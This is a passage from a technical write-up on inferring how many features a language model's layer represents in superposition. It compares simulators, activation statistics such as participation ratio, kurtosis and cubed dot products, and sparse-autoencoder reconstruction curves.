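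The correlation scale is limited to 0.12 because slightly larger values stop having any effect. If the shared part of any feature's normal number exceeds 99% of its variance, the program shrinks all the loadings until none does. At rank 25 and 16,384 features, this starts at a scale of about 0.13, and beyond that the shrinking exactly cancels any increase in the scale. If the prior ran up to 0.25, the highest value Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tried, about half its draws would be effectively the same setting.

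The last entry, $\kappa$, isn't in the existing generator. With random directions, $N$ and $D$ fix the overlap almost completely, so estimating $N$ would amount to estimating the overlap too. To separate them, one could give each tree $t$ a common random direction $v_t$ and mix it with a private random direction $u_i$ for each feature:

$$d_i \propto \sqrt{\kappa}\,v_t+\sqrt{1-\kappa}\,u_i.$$

Two features in the same tree would then have a cosine of about $\kappa$. At $\kappa=0$, the generator reduces to the original one. This assumes that features in the same tree overlap positively, but the opposite sometimes happens in trained toy networks.

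### Learning the directions

One could instead let a small network choose the directions. Elhage and colleagues introduced such a network in 2022. Its input $x$ is the list of all $N$ feature strengths. A matrix $W$ compresses the list to $D$ numbers, and the same matrix, transposed, tries to restore it:

$$h = Wx,\qquad x' = \max(0,\ W^{\top}h+\beta).$$

Training adjusts $W$ and the offsets $\beta$ to minimise the squared error between $x'$ and $x$, optionally with more weight on important features. The compressed vector $h$ is a sum of the columns of $W$, each multiplied by its feature's strength, so the trained columns can therefore replace the random directions in the generator.

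Elhage and colleagues explain the result as a balance between two forces. For a version of the network without the final step that removes negative values, and with equally important features, the loss behaves like

$$\sum_i(1-\lVert W_i\rVert^2)^2+\sum_{i\neq j}(W_i\cdot W_j)^2.$$

The first term rewards the network for representing a feature at full length, and the second penalises overlap. Together they nearly match the formula for the generator's optional step for pushing directions apart, so that step roughly corresponds to training a linear network on independent features. If the network instead sets negative outputs to zero, then when only one feature is active, another feature's negative overlap with it is no longer penalised, because the negative output it produces is removed.

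The best arrangement then depends on which features fire together. In the small networks that Elhage and colleagues trained, features that always fired together had perpendicular directions if there was room, and lay side by side if there wasn't. In denser data, each pair merged into a single direction. Features that never fired together tended to have opposite directions. Siblings in the generator's trees never fire together, so a trained network might well give them negative overlaps, whereas the $\kappa$ formula gives them positive ones.

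#### Correlated features

In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) replaced invented correlations with those of real text. Their features were the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, excluding very common words such as prepositions. Each input recorded which of these words appeared in a block of 20 lines or paragraphs. They trained the same kind of network on about 1.6 million of these inputs.

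They found that interference can help. "Christmas" and "December" often appear together, so if their directions overlap, the presence of one correctly counts as evidence for the other. The network used this kind of overlap for "Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members, which were too rare to get nearly independent dimensions. It could hardly reconstruct any of these words when the word appeared alone, but in real contexts it recovered more than half of the variance of each. For 81% of the validation samples that contained "Beatles", the other words improved the reconstruction.

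As a result, related words formed clusters, and the twelve months formed a circle in calendar order. The clusters were distinct when the network had 200 dimensions and weaker when it had 800. Distinct clusters returned at 800 dimensions when the researchers added weight decay, a penalty on large weights that is common in language-model training. The penalty favours keeping only the $D$ main patterns of co-occurrence, because this requires squared weights that add up to just $D$. Keeping $N$ features distinct requires $N$ directions of roughly unit length, which brings the total to about $N$.

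This seems to conflict with the finding that correlated features tend to have perpendicular directions. Prieto and colleagues attribute the difference to the data. In the earlier experiments with correlated pairs, every independent pattern of variation carried a lot of variance, so the network couldn't drop any of them without adding a lot of error. In text, relatively few patterns carry most of the variance. Geometry therefore depends on the whole structure of the correlations, not just their average strength. The generator's random correlations are probably too weak to produce such clusters, though its trees might.

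#### Features that get no direction

Guo and colleagues studied the same network in September 2026 with equally important features, usually 10,000 of them. They found that a narrow network leaves some features out altogether. Even when all the features had identical statistics, the trained directions split into a group with lengths near one and a group with lengths near zero. As the width increased, fewer directions had lengths near zero, and above a critical width none did.

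The reason is that leaving a feature out costs a fixed amount, while including it creates interference that grows with L0 and falls with width. For the strengths they used, which were uniform between 0 and 2, their approximation gives a critical width of

$$D^{*}\approx L_0\,\ln\frac{N}{L_0}.$$

For the benchmark's values, the critical width is about 210, well below 768, so a trained network would probably represent all 16,384 features. With an L0 of 300 and a million features, the critical width would be about 2,400, and a layer of width 768 would omit many of the features. The formula applies to features that fire equally often. If firing rates follow a power law instead, the critical width is higher, and the network omits the rarest features first.

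A simulator with learned directions therefore has two feature counts, the number present in the data and the number that the layer represents. The goal of SBI is to estimate the second, $N$, but the user sets the first. Guo and colleagues suggest running the inference in the other direction, since the critical width and the loss depend on the data's statistics and might indirectly reveal the number of features in natural language.

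Their results also support using random directions in the simplest case. When they forced all the directions to have equal length, the mean squared cosine reached its theoretical minimum, which is close to the value for random directions when $N$ is much larger than $D$. But when feature frequencies follow a power law, frequent features overlap less with the others, and a generator with random directions doesn't reproduce this.

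#### What happens to the overlap parameter

With learned directions, $\kappa$ is no longer needed. Given the number of features $N$, their firing statistics and strengths, and $D$, training produces $W$, and the overlaps can be calculated from its columns. The prior on overlap, given those parameters, then includes only the overlaps the toy network would learn. This leaves fewer parameters to infer, and it would let any evidence about overlap count as evidence about $N$ and the correlations.

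Using learned directions requires a strong assumption that real layers arrange features as this toy network does. A language model isn't trained to reconstruct a list of features, and some features matter far more than others to its predictions. Prieto and colleagues' results show that weight decay alone can change the geometry, so it would have to be fixed or added to $\theta$, as would the importance weights. Learned directions also differ in length, which changes how strongly features appear in the activations. For a first attempt, random directions with an adjustable $\kappa$ seem safer, because they leave the overlap to be estimated. Repeating the estimate with learned directions would help check whether the answer depends on that choice.

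### Simulation speed

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measured the generator's speed on one Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip. It produced about 600,000 activation vectors per second with fewer than 1,000 features, about 300,000 with 16,000 features, and about 7,000 with a million features. At these speeds, a data set of one million vectors takes about three seconds with 16,000 features and nearly two and a half minutes with a million. Ten thousand such data sets, each with a different $\theta$, would take about nine hours with 16,000 features and about 17 days with a million.

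Learning the directions takes far more computation. Guo and colleagues trained each toy network for 30,000 steps, with as many new inputs per step as there were features. For 16,384 features that is 490 million inputs per setting, which the generator would need about 27 minutes to produce, not counting training. Under the same recipe, the training computation grows with the square of $N$, so going from 16,384 features to about a million would multiply it by roughly 4,000.

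## Statistics computed directly from activations

The summary statistics that require the least compute for comparing real and simulated activations are calculated directly from the activations, with no further training. Three of them constrain different parts of $\theta$: how evenly the variance spreads over directions, how heavy the tails are along random directions, and the average cubed dot product of two activations. Together they could in principle determine $N$, but only under strong assumptions about how features activate and which directions they point in.

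The derivations below start from the simplest simulator, in which features fire independently and have random directions. Let $\tilde a$ be an activation vector minus the average activation. The running example has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Each feature has strength 1 and fires with probability 0.0021, so L0 is 34.

### Covariance

The covariance matrix $C$ of the activations has $D$ eigenvalues $\lambda_k$, which are the variances along its principal components. The participation ratio,

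$$PR = \frac{(\sum_k \lambda_k)^2}{\sum_k \lambda_k^2},$$

is $D$ if the variance is the same in every direction and 1 if it all lies along one.

Let $v_i$ be the variance of $c_i$, counting the inputs on which the feature is off. With independent features, $C = \sum_i v_i\, d_i d_i^{\top}$. The eigenvalues add up to $\sum_i v_i$, and their squares add up to

$$\sum_k \lambda_k^2 = \sum_i v_i^2 + \sum_{i\neq j} v_i v_j\,(d_i\cdot d_j)^2.$$

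The squared cosine of two random directions averages $1/D$. Substituting this and dividing by $(\sum_i v_i)^2$ gives, apart from a factor of $1-1/D$ on the last term,

$$\frac{1}{PR} \approx \frac{1}{D} + \frac{1}{N_{\rm eff}}, \qquad N_{\rm eff} = \frac{(\sum_i v_i)^2}{\sum_i v_i^2}.$$

This $N_{\rm eff}$ is related to the entropy-based count in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, but is calculated from variances instead of SAE latents. It equals $N$ when all the variances are equal.

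$PR$ saturates when features far outnumber dimensions. In 768 dimensions, it is 734 for 16,384 equal features and 767 for a million. The full list of eigenvalues also changes little. By the Marchenko–Pastur law, a standard result about large random matrices, the eigenvalues divided by their mean lie between $(1-\sqrt{D/N})^2$ and $(1+\sqrt{D/N})^2$. That range is 0.61 to 1.48 for 16,384 features and 0.95 to 1.06 for a million.

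Estimating the covariance from a finite number of inputs, $n$, adds a spread of its own. The sum of squared eigenvalues then becomes an average of $(\tilde a_s\cdot\tilde a_t)^2$ over all $n^2$ pairs of inputs, including $n$ pairs that match an input with itself. If lengths don't vary much, those self-pairs add about $1/n$ to the formula:

$$\frac{1}{PR_n} \approx \frac{1}{D} + \frac{1}{N_{\rm eff}} + \frac{1}{n}.$$

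A layer with unlimited features, measured on 16,384 inputs, has the same spectrum as a layer with 16,384 features measured on unlimited inputs. Unless inputs far outnumber features, the raw spectrum mostly shows sampling noise.

This bias can be corrected. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) derives a formula of the same form for brain recordings, with the number of recorded neurons in place of $D$. Its estimator removes the biases from finite numbers of inputs and neurons by leaving out products in which an input or a neuron is paired with itself. If feature directions are random, a layer's coordinates behave like $D$ neurons sampled from an infinite population, so this estimator would return $N_{\rm eff}$ itself. In SBI, one can also simulate as many inputs as there are real ones, so that the simulated and real statistics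 have the same bias.

A worse problem is that $PR$ gives information about $N$ only if the feature directions are random. If a network with equal features reduced the sum of squared cosines to its minimum of $N(N-D)/D$, $PR$ would be exactly $D$ for any $N$. Clustering, in contrast, lowers $PR$. If all 16,384 features belonged to groups of 85, the size of the benchmark's trees, and each had a cosine of 0.3 with the others in its group, $PR$ would be the same as for about 1,900 random features. Detecting a million features this way would require knowing the average squared cosine to within one part in 1,300.

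Correlated firing also lowers $PR$. A set of random directions looks the same after any rotation of the features' coordinates, so one can replace the features with uncorrelated combinations of them and reuse the formula. The sum of $v_i^2$ becomes the sum of all squared entries in the covariance matrix of the strengths. For equal variances and a root-mean-square correlation $\rho$ between features,

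$$N_{\rm eff} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho^2}.$$

As the number of features grows, $N_{\rm eff}$ levels off at $1/\rho^2$. With $\rho = 0.05$, it is 390 for 16,384 features and 400 for a million. For rare features, the benchmark's correlations are far weaker than 0.05. Applied to the running example, they make $\rho$ about 0.001 and lower $N_{\rm eff}$ by only 2%.

Hierarchy matters more, because a feature's covariance with each of its ancestors is roughly its own firing probability. In a four-level hierarchy where each parent's firing splits equally among four children, these covariances reduce $N_{\rm eff}$ by a factor of 1.6.

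### Kurtosis along random directions

Excess kurtosis measures how heavy a distribution's tails are compared with those of a normal distribution, which has an excess kurtosis of zero. It is the fourth cumulant divided by the squared variance. Cumulants are convenient here because each cumulant of a sum of independent variables is the sum of the variables' cumulants of the same order.

Take a random unit vector $u$ and project the activations onto it. Feature $i$ contributes $c_i$ times $w_i = d_i\cdot u$, which is roughly normal with variance $1/D$. The projection therefore has variance $\sum_i v_i w_i^2$ and fourth cumulant $\sum_i \kappa_4(c_i)\, w_i^4$. On average $w_i^2$ is $1/D$ and $w_i^4$ is $3/D^2$, so $D$ cancels:

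$$\text{excess kurtosis} \approx \frac{3\sum_i \kappa_4(c_i)}{(\sum_i v_i)^2}.$$

For a rare feature with strength $y$ when it fires, $v_i \approx p\,E[y^2]$ and $\kappa_4(c_i)\approx p\,E[y^4]$. With $N$ such features,

$$\text{excess kurtosis} \approx \frac{3\,E[y^4]}{L_0\,E[y^2]^2}.$$

The running example gives $3/34$, or 0.088. $N$ appears only through $Np$, so this statistic is informative about L0 and not about $N$.

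A second derivation of the same result shows more clearly what the statistic measures. Projecting a given activation onto random directions gives roughly normal numbers with variance $\lVert\tilde a\rVert^2/D$. Longer activations give more widely scattered numbers, so mixing activations of different lengths produces heavy tails. *Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy* (Ahnouch and Elaachak, 2026) uses the underlying identity: a normal variable whose variance is random, with mean 1 and variance $V$, has an excess kurtosis of $3V$. Here $V$ is the relative variance of the squared length, apart from a small correction of $2/D$.

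When all strengths are 1, the squared length is approximately the number of active features, $K$, so the excess kurtosis is about $3\,\text{Var}(K)/E[K]^2$. If the features are rare and independent, $\text{Var}(K)\approx L_0$, which gives the earlier formula, $3/L_0$. If exactly 34 features fired on every input, the excess kurtosis would be near zero, and the formula would give an $L_0$ far above 34.

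Correlation and hierarchy usually make $K$ vary more:

- In trees where every active parent has exactly one active child, features fire in chains of four. $K$ is then four times the number of active chains, and the excess kurtosis rises from $3/L_0$ to $12/L_0$.
- Adding the benchmark's correlations to the running example raises the excess kurtosis from 0.09 to about 0.40. These correlations are negative as often as positive, but the effects don't cancel. For features this rare, a correlation of $-0.05$ multiplies joint firing by 0.6, which doesn't fully offset the factor of 1.6 for $+0.05$.

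The benchmark can be used to check the formula for independent features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso matched its activation lengths to those of Pythia-160m, with a mean of 28 and a standard deviation of 5, which implies an excess kurtosis of about 0.38. From this, the formula would give an L0 of 8, but the benchmark's actual L0 is 34. The formula would also give 8 for the real layer, and that estimate could be just as wrong.

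The distribution of strengths matters as well. If strengths are exponentially distributed instead of constant, the excess kurtosis is $18/L_0$, six times higher.

### Cubed dot products

Capture-recapture, which ecologists use to estimate how many fish live in a lake, could also be used to estimate the number of features, $N$. Ecologists catch some fish, mark and release them, and later catch some more. The smaller the share of marked fish in the second catch, the higher the estimate. Similarly, two inputs that each activate $L_0$ of $N$ equally likely features share $L_0^2/N$ of them on average, so if one could count the shared features, dividing $L_0^2$ by their average number would give $N$.

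The dot product of two activations depends on how many features they share, because each shared feature adds about 1 when strengths are 1. But overlaps between different features also contribute. After centring, the dot product averages zero and its square averages $L_0^2(1/D + 1/N)$, which is the covariance result in another form. In the running example, overlaps between different features account for 1.5 of the average square, and shared features for only 0.07.

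Cubing solves this problem. For independent inputs with activations $\tilde a$ and $\tilde a'$, expanding the cube and averaging gives

$$E[(\tilde a\cdot\tilde a')^3] = \sum_{i,j}\kappa_3(c_i)\,\kappa_3(c_j)\,(d_i\cdot d_j)^3,$$

where $\kappa_3$ is the third cumulant, which for a rare feature is about $p\,E[y^3]$. Terms with $i=j$ have a cosine of 1. The others have small cosines that are as often negative as positive, so their cubes average out. For equal firing rates, what remains is

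$$E[(\tilde a\cdot\tilde a')^3] \approx \sum_i \kappa_3(c_i)^2 \approx \frac{L_0^2\,E[y^3]^2}{N}.$$

In the running example, the signal is $34^2/16{,}384$, or about 0.07. The dot product of a single pair has a variance of $34^2/734$, or 1.58. The cube of a normal variable with variance $\sigma^2$ has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{15}\,\sigma^3$, which here is about 7.7, far larger than the signal. The average over $m$ independent pairs has a standard error of $7.7/\sqrt m$, which equals the signal at roughly 12,000 pairs.

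This takes few inputs, because 155 activations form almost 12,000 pairs. Dot products that share an activation are nearly uncorrelated here, since the dot products with any fixed activation are negative about as often as positive. An error of 10% would take about 1,500 activations. The number needed grows in proportion to $N$, so a million features would take about 90,000 activations. In real text, the two inputs in a pair should come from different documents, because neighbouring words share topics and would make $N$ look too small.

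Dividing by the cube of the mean squared length removes the dependence on scale:

$$\frac{E[(\tilde a\cdot\tilde a')^3]}{E[\lVert\tilde a\rVert^2]^3}\approx\frac{E[y^3]^2}{E[y^2]^3}\cdot\frac{1}{L_0 N}.$$

The kurtosis gives L0, and this ratio then gives $N$. If feature strengths are exponentially distributed, assuming they are constant would make the estimate of L0 a sixth of its true value but the estimate of $N$ only a third too high, because most of the error cancels.

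Hierarchy produces a similar cancellation. In the four-level trees, the cubed statistic is 3.4 times, and the kurtosis four times, what independent features with the same firing rates would give, so the inferred $N$ changes by less than 20%. Correlation causes a larger error. In the running example, the benchmark's correlations raise the kurtosis by a factor of 4.5 but the cubed statistic by only about 13%, so the two formulas together give an $N$ four times too large. SBI would not use these formulas directly, since the simulator includes correlation, but it would still have to determine the correlation scale from other evidence or report a wide range for $N$.

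The arrangement of directions can still distort the estimate. In the clustered example with a cosine of 0.3, the cubed statistic rises by a factor of 3.3, compared with 8.6 for the covariance. Opposite directions cause a larger error. For the two opposite features that share one dimension, the third cumulant of $h$ is zero, so the estimate of $N$ would be infinite. The same would happen in a wide layer if every feature had an equally active partner pointing the opposite way, an arrangement that occurs in small trained networks.

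All of these statistics also give most weight to frequent and strong features, and very rare ones barely affect them.

### Spectra of real layers

Real spectra differ greatly from the narrow ranges derived above. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that the first principal component held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten language models. If one component holds a share $w$, $PR$ can't exceed $1/w^2$, so it is at most about 2.0 for Gemma-2-9B, where the share was 70%, and 1.1 for GPT-2, where it was 97%.

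The cause is massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few dimensions at a few token positions. In Llama-3.1-8B they occur mainly at the first position of the text, and excluding that position reduced the first component's share from 97% to 3%. In Qwen-2.5-7B the share was still 99.7% after the same exclusion, so no single rule for excluding positions works for every model.

This may explain why results differ between studies. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found that models with large values in their middle layers needed one or two components to reach 50–90% of the variance in those layers, while others needed hundreds. Llama-3-8B was in the second group, with maximum values of 30 to 40, compared with about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. The study measured activations at words within sentences, so it probably left out the first position.

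In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) trained models the size of the smallest GPT-2, with 768 dimensions, and measured a $PR$ of about 10 in the middle layers and 70 or more in the last. The formula converts these to an $N_{\rm eff}$ of about 10 and 77 or more, which are too low to be plausible counts of features. Independent features whose variances are inversely proportional to the square root of their rank would give a $PR$ of about 685 for $N = 16{,}384$. If the variances were inversely proportional to rank itself, the $PR$ would be 59 for 16,384 features and 108 for a million. A low $PR$ shows that a few directions dominate, but it is very weak evidence of how many weaker features there are.

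The spectrum also changes during training. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) tracked the OLMo and Pythia models and found that the eigenvalues roughly follow a power law. The effective rank, an entropy-based measure similar to $PR$, collapsed, then grew two- to threefold, and later shrank again. These changes could equally reflect new features or changes in the strengths of existing ones.

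A practical response is to remove the dominant directions from both the real and simulated activations before computing any statistics. Li and colleagues' results suggest that this loses little useful information. Removing the top ten directions from Pythia-1B's final representation changed its accuracy on a science quiz from 83.8% to 84.9%, while keeping only those ten reduced it to 22.5%.

This step is essential for the cubed dot products. If one direction held 30% of the variance in the running example and had a skewness of just 0.1, it would add about 10.6 to a statistic whose signal is 0.07.

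Removing a few directions seems safer than whitening, which rescales all directions to equal variance. Whitening would also remove the imbalance, but it amplifies the weakest directions. In the image encoders that Ahnouch and Elaachak studied, whitening reduced the leading directions' share of the squared length from 66–69% to between 9% and 27%. The remaining squared length came from directions that are effectively noise in these encoders.

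### Outlier dimensions and measured kurtosis

Published kurtosis figures vary widely, mainly because researchers measure along different directions. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) treated the coordinates of a single activation as a sample and calculated their kurtosis, which is 3 for normal data. In a 200-million-parameter model, the kurtosis was far above 3. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 dimensions were outliers, with some value above 6. After the activations were randomly rotated, the kurtosis was almost exactly 3.

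*Activation Outliers in Transformer Quantization* (2026) reported that kurtosis rose from 9 at the embeddings of a 12-layer model to 271 at layer 11, where the top 1% of activations held 55% of the energy. The formula for random directions doesn't apply to these figures, because they depend on large values lining up with individual neurons. Inserting 271 into the formula would give an L0 of about 0.01.

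The alignment seems to be a side effect of training. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah suspected Adam, a common training algorithm that rescales each coordinate separately. A follow-up post, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, reproduced the outliers in a model with only 12 million parameters. The simulator has no special axes, so it can't reproduce this alignment, but it doesn't need to, because rotating the activations doesn't change $PR$, the average kurtosis over random directions or the dot products. The size of the outliers still affects these statistics. For example, if one position in 1,024 carried 97% of the variance, the excess kurtosis along random directions would be about 2,900.

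*ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026) measured kurtosis along random directions, using a million activations per layer from GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base, and found values close to zero. However, it first scaled every activation to the same length. Variation in length produces excess kurtosis along random directions, so the scaling almost guarantees kurtosis near zero and removes the information about L0. The measurement would be easy to repeat without the scaling, ideally after removing massive activations.

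Normalisation inside a network can have the same effect. Ahnouch and Elaachak found excess kurtosis between −0.01 and 0.04 along the original axes of six image encoders, whose activation lengths varied by only 2% to 7%. The encoder with the least variation, DINOv2, ends in a layer that standardises each activation, so its low kurtosis is not evidence of a high L0.

Liu and Han also looked along directions that were not random. SAE decoder directions had higher kurtosis than random ones, and directions found by independent component analysis (ICA), which searches for the least normal projections, had the highest. The additive model predicts this pattern. A mixture of independent sources never has more extreme kurtosis than its most extreme source, as *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (2026) explains, so projections that isolate one feature should stand out. Along the direction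 of a feature with strength 1, interference has a variance of about $L_0/D$, and the feature's own contribution to the excess kurtosis is

$$\frac{p}{(p+L_0/D)^2}.$$

In the running example, this is about 1, more than ten times the value along a random direction. With a million features and the same L0, it would be 0.02 and hard to detect.

The expression is at most $D/(4L_0)$ for any firing probability, or 5.6 in the running example. Liu and Han's illustrative ICA components have values from 23 to 298. The features behind them either are several times stronger than average or lie in directions with much less interference than random placement would produce. The simulator proposed earlier gives all features the same mean strength, so it may not match these values well. ICA kurtosis could be a useful extra statistic, but it requires fitting ICA separately to every simulated data set.

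No one seems to have published a measurement of the cubed dot products in a language model, although this is the statistic that depends most directly on $N$.

### Statistics against parameters

The table shows how each statistic changes when one entry of $\theta$ increases and the others stay fixed. One of these statistics is the mean squared length of the centred activations, which sets the overall scale and is about $L_0\,E[y^2]$ when features are rare. The table's entries assume there are no massive activations.

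| Parameter | Mean squared length | $PR$ | Kurtosis along random directions | Scaled cubed dot product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature count $N$ | No change | Rises towards $D$ | No change | Falls as $1/N$ |
| L0 | Rises in proportion | No change | Falls as $1/L_0$ | Falls as $1/L_0$ |
| Power-law exponent $\alpha$ | Little change | Falls | Little change | Rises |
| Correlation scale $s$ | No change | Falls slightly | Rises strongly | Rises slightly |
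| Share of features in trees | Little change | Falls | Rises | Rises |
| Mean strength $\mu$ | Rises as $\mu^2$ | No change | No change | No change |
| Relative spread $\sigma/\mu$ | Rises | No change | Rises | Rises |
| Clustering $\kappa$ | Little change | Falls | Little change | Rises |

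## Statistics obtained by training sparse autoencoders

Counting an SAE's latents is an unreliable way to count features, but SAEs can still help estimate their number. One can train an SAE on real activations and another, with the same settings, on simulated activations, then compare the results. If SAEs miss rare features or merge related ones, they should do so in much the same way on both datasets, as long as the simulated activations resemble the real ones.

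### Indirect inference

Economists call this approach indirect inference. They use it for models that are easy to simulate but hard to fit. They fit a simpler, "auxiliary" model to the real data, fit it again to data simulated at many settings $\theta$, and look for the setting at which the fits agree. If $\hat\beta$ is the list of numbers from the real fit and $\bar\beta(\theta)$ is the average list from simulations at $\theta$, the estimate minimises

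$$\big(\hat\beta-\bar\beta(\theta)\big)^{\top}\,\Omega\,\big(\hat\beta-\bar\beta(\theta)\big),$$

where the matrix $\Omega$ gives more weight to the numbers that one can measure precisely. In a Bayesian version, $\hat\beta$ simply joins the other summary statistics.

The auxiliary model can be wrong, as long as its results differ between the settings one wants to tell apart. Suppose each value in a series is a new random shock plus $m$ times the previous shock. A regression of each value on the previous value uses the wrong model, and its slope is $m/(1+m^2)$ rather than $m$. One can still work back from the slope to $m$, but a slope of 0.4 fits both $m=0.5$ and $m=2$, so the slope can't distinguish those two settings.

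An SAE's weights can't serve as $\hat\beta$ directly, because there are too many of them (about 6.3 million with 4,096 latents and 768 dimensions) and the order of the latents changes with the random seed. The comparison needs a few numbers that don't depend on that order, and the table lists six candidates. The links in the middle column come mostly from reasoning, since experiments have tested only a few of them.

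| Statistic | Entries of $\theta$ that should move it | What else moves it |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error, at one or several widths | $N$, L0, $\alpha$ | SAE design, number of active latents, noise |
| Firing frequencies of latents | $\alpha$ | SAE width |
| Co-firing between latents | Correlation scale, share of features in trees | Competition between latents, merged features |
| Cosines between decoder directions | Clustering $\kappa$ | Starting directions, duplicate latents |
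| Agreement across seeds and widths | $N$, L0 | Length of training, SAE design |
| Dead latents | $N$ | SAE design, training tricks |

Because of the last column, the real and simulated runs must share the same SAE design, width, number of active latents, preprocessing and amount of training data. This requires training at least one SAE for every simulated setting.

### Reconstruction error

Reconstruction error is the steadiest of these statistics. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) compared it with six benchmark evaluations of SAE quality, using 28 checkpoints saved from each of four SAEs during training on the language model Gemma-2-2B. Reconstruction error separated the SAEs more clearly than any of the six evaluations and fluctuated less between checkpoints. The evaluations also rely on labelled text or on the language model, so they have no exact counterpart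 for artificial activations.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measured how their generator's settings affect explained variance, using SAEs with 4,096 latents, 25 active on average. They changed superposition by varying the width $D$ between 256 and 1,536 while keeping the number of features at 16,384. With more superposition, every SAE design but one explained clearly less variance, and the latents matched the planted features less well.

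This is weaker evidence about $N$ than it seems, because in a real layer $D$ is known and only $N$ is unknown. For random directions, the changes to $D$ moved the overlap $\rho_{\rm mm}$ between about 0.26 and 0.11. In 768 dimensions, raising $N$ from 1,000 to a million moves it only from 0.12 to 0.18. The interference along a feature's direction has a variance of about $L_0/D$, which doesn't depend on $N$. A more relevant experiment would change $N$ and hold $D$ and $L_0$ fixed.

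Explained variance changed only slightly as they raised the correlation scale from 0 to 0.25, and negligibly as they raised the correlation rank from 1 to 100. However, both experiments covered only weak correlations, and stronger ones might well matter more. In their generator, a typical correlation between two features' normal numbers is $s^2\sqrt{r}$, where $s$ is the scale and $r$ the rank. It couldn't go much above 0.08 in the first experiment, because raising the scale past a certain point has no effect, and it ranged from 0.006 to 0.06 in the second.

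The matching-pursuit SAE was the exception to the superposition result. It picks latents one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before picking the next. It explained more variance as superposition rose, even though its latents matched the planted features less well. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that it uses the overlaps between features to improve its reconstructions.

That makes it a poor tool for finding features but possibly a good one for indirect inference. One could train a matching-pursuit SAE and an ordinary one on the same activations and use the difference in explained variance as a statistic. Superposition moves the two explained variances in opposite directions, so their difference should respond more strongly than either alone. The difference would also respond to L0, since matching-pursuit SAEs explained more variance when features fired more often, while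 the other designs didn't.

### Error against width

Training SAEs of several widths gives a curve. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, derived its shape for an idealised SAE that spends one latent on each feature, starting with the most frequent. If all features are equally strong, the unexplained share of the variance, $U$, is roughly the share of all firings that comes from features the SAE hasn't reached. With $W$ latents and firing probabilities proportional to $i^{-\alpha}$, this gives

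$$U(W)\propto W^{-(\alpha-1)}\quad\text{if }\alpha>1\text{ and }N\text{ is very large},$$

$$U(W)\approx 1-\left(\frac{W}{N}\right)^{1-\alpha}\quad\text{if }\alpha<1.$$

The first line is their result, and its curve depends on $\alpha$ but not on $N$. The second line follows from the same sum for a finite $N$, and its curve depends directly on $N$. With $\alpha=0.5$ and 4,096 latents, the unexplained share is 50% for 16,384 features and 94% for a million.

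Real SAEs are far from this ideal. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested four designs on its 3,200 planted features, giving each SAE the correct number of latents and the correct L0. When all features fired equally often, the popular BatchTopK design explained about 67% of the variance, but only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. The TopK design, which keeps the same number of latents active on every input, recovered 99.9% of the features. When firing probabilities varied widely, TopK recovered 43% and the other three designs 7–9%, almost all of them among the most frequent. The explained variance was then about 71%.

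An SAE can therefore explain most of the variance with directions that match hardly any features, so inserting measured errors into the formulas above is not a sound way to estimate $N$. The curve has to come from the simulator instead. The experiment also suggests that error at a single width constrains $\alpha$ only weakly, since two very different distributions of firing rates gave 67% and 71%.

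Measured curves of error against width roughly follow power laws. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* that error scaled as width to the power of about −0.26 for GPT-2 small, but only −0.04 for random Gaussian data with the same number of dimensions. GPT-2's activations evidently have structure that extra latents can capture. In the simulator, a higher L0 should flatten the curve, because a sum of many small contributions is close to Gaussian.

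Gao and colleagues also needed a constant term for the error that remains however wide the SAE is. For GPT-4, they estimated this error at about 20% of the variance with 32 active latents and 18% with 128. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) fitted the same kind of curve to SAEs with about 60 active latents on Gemma 2 9B, and that curve also levelled off above zero.

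Gao and colleagues suspect that part of each activation is unstructured noise, which the simulator lacks. But the SAEs in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* left about 30% of the variance unexplained on noiseless data, even with one latent per feature, so a large error can persist without noise. Before adding noise to the simulator, it would be worth checking whether simulated curves level off at a similar height.

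The exponent also depends on how one trains the SAE. In the GPT-4 fit, it is about −0.16 with 32 active latents and −0.22 with 128. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) gives exponents between −0.12 and −0.18 for embeddings of scientific abstracts, depending on the number of active latents and whether the abstracts are about astronomy or computer science.

A single exponent can also hide a bend in the curve of error against width. The GPT-2 SAEs in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) had errors of 2.72 at 768 latents and 1.46 at 12,288. The exponent was −0.29 over the first doubling of width but only −0.16 over the last. The number of active latents also rose from 35 to 44, so width doesn't explain all of the improvement. Comparing errors at each width seems better than comparing fitted exponents.

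Massive activations distort the fraction of variance that an SAE leaves unexplained, but apparently not the proportional change in that fraction as the SAE's width changes. In Delisle and Tan's GPT-2 experiments, a standard SAE left 0.7% of the total variance unexplained, but 14.9% of the variance in what they call content, which excludes the massive activations. Halving the SAE's width raised both figures by 18%, and doubling it lowered both by 12%.

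Finally, the curve could reflect features that the simulator doesn't contain. Some features may vary along a circle or a more complicated surface instead of a single direction. An SAE can keep reducing its error by covering such a surface with more latents instead of learning rarer features. In one of Michaud and colleagues' numerical examples, an idealised SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features. They don't know whether this happens in practice, but their main evidence against it is that SAEs gained little from using more than about two latents per dimension when a feature's strength varied as well as its position on the surface.

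### How latents fire

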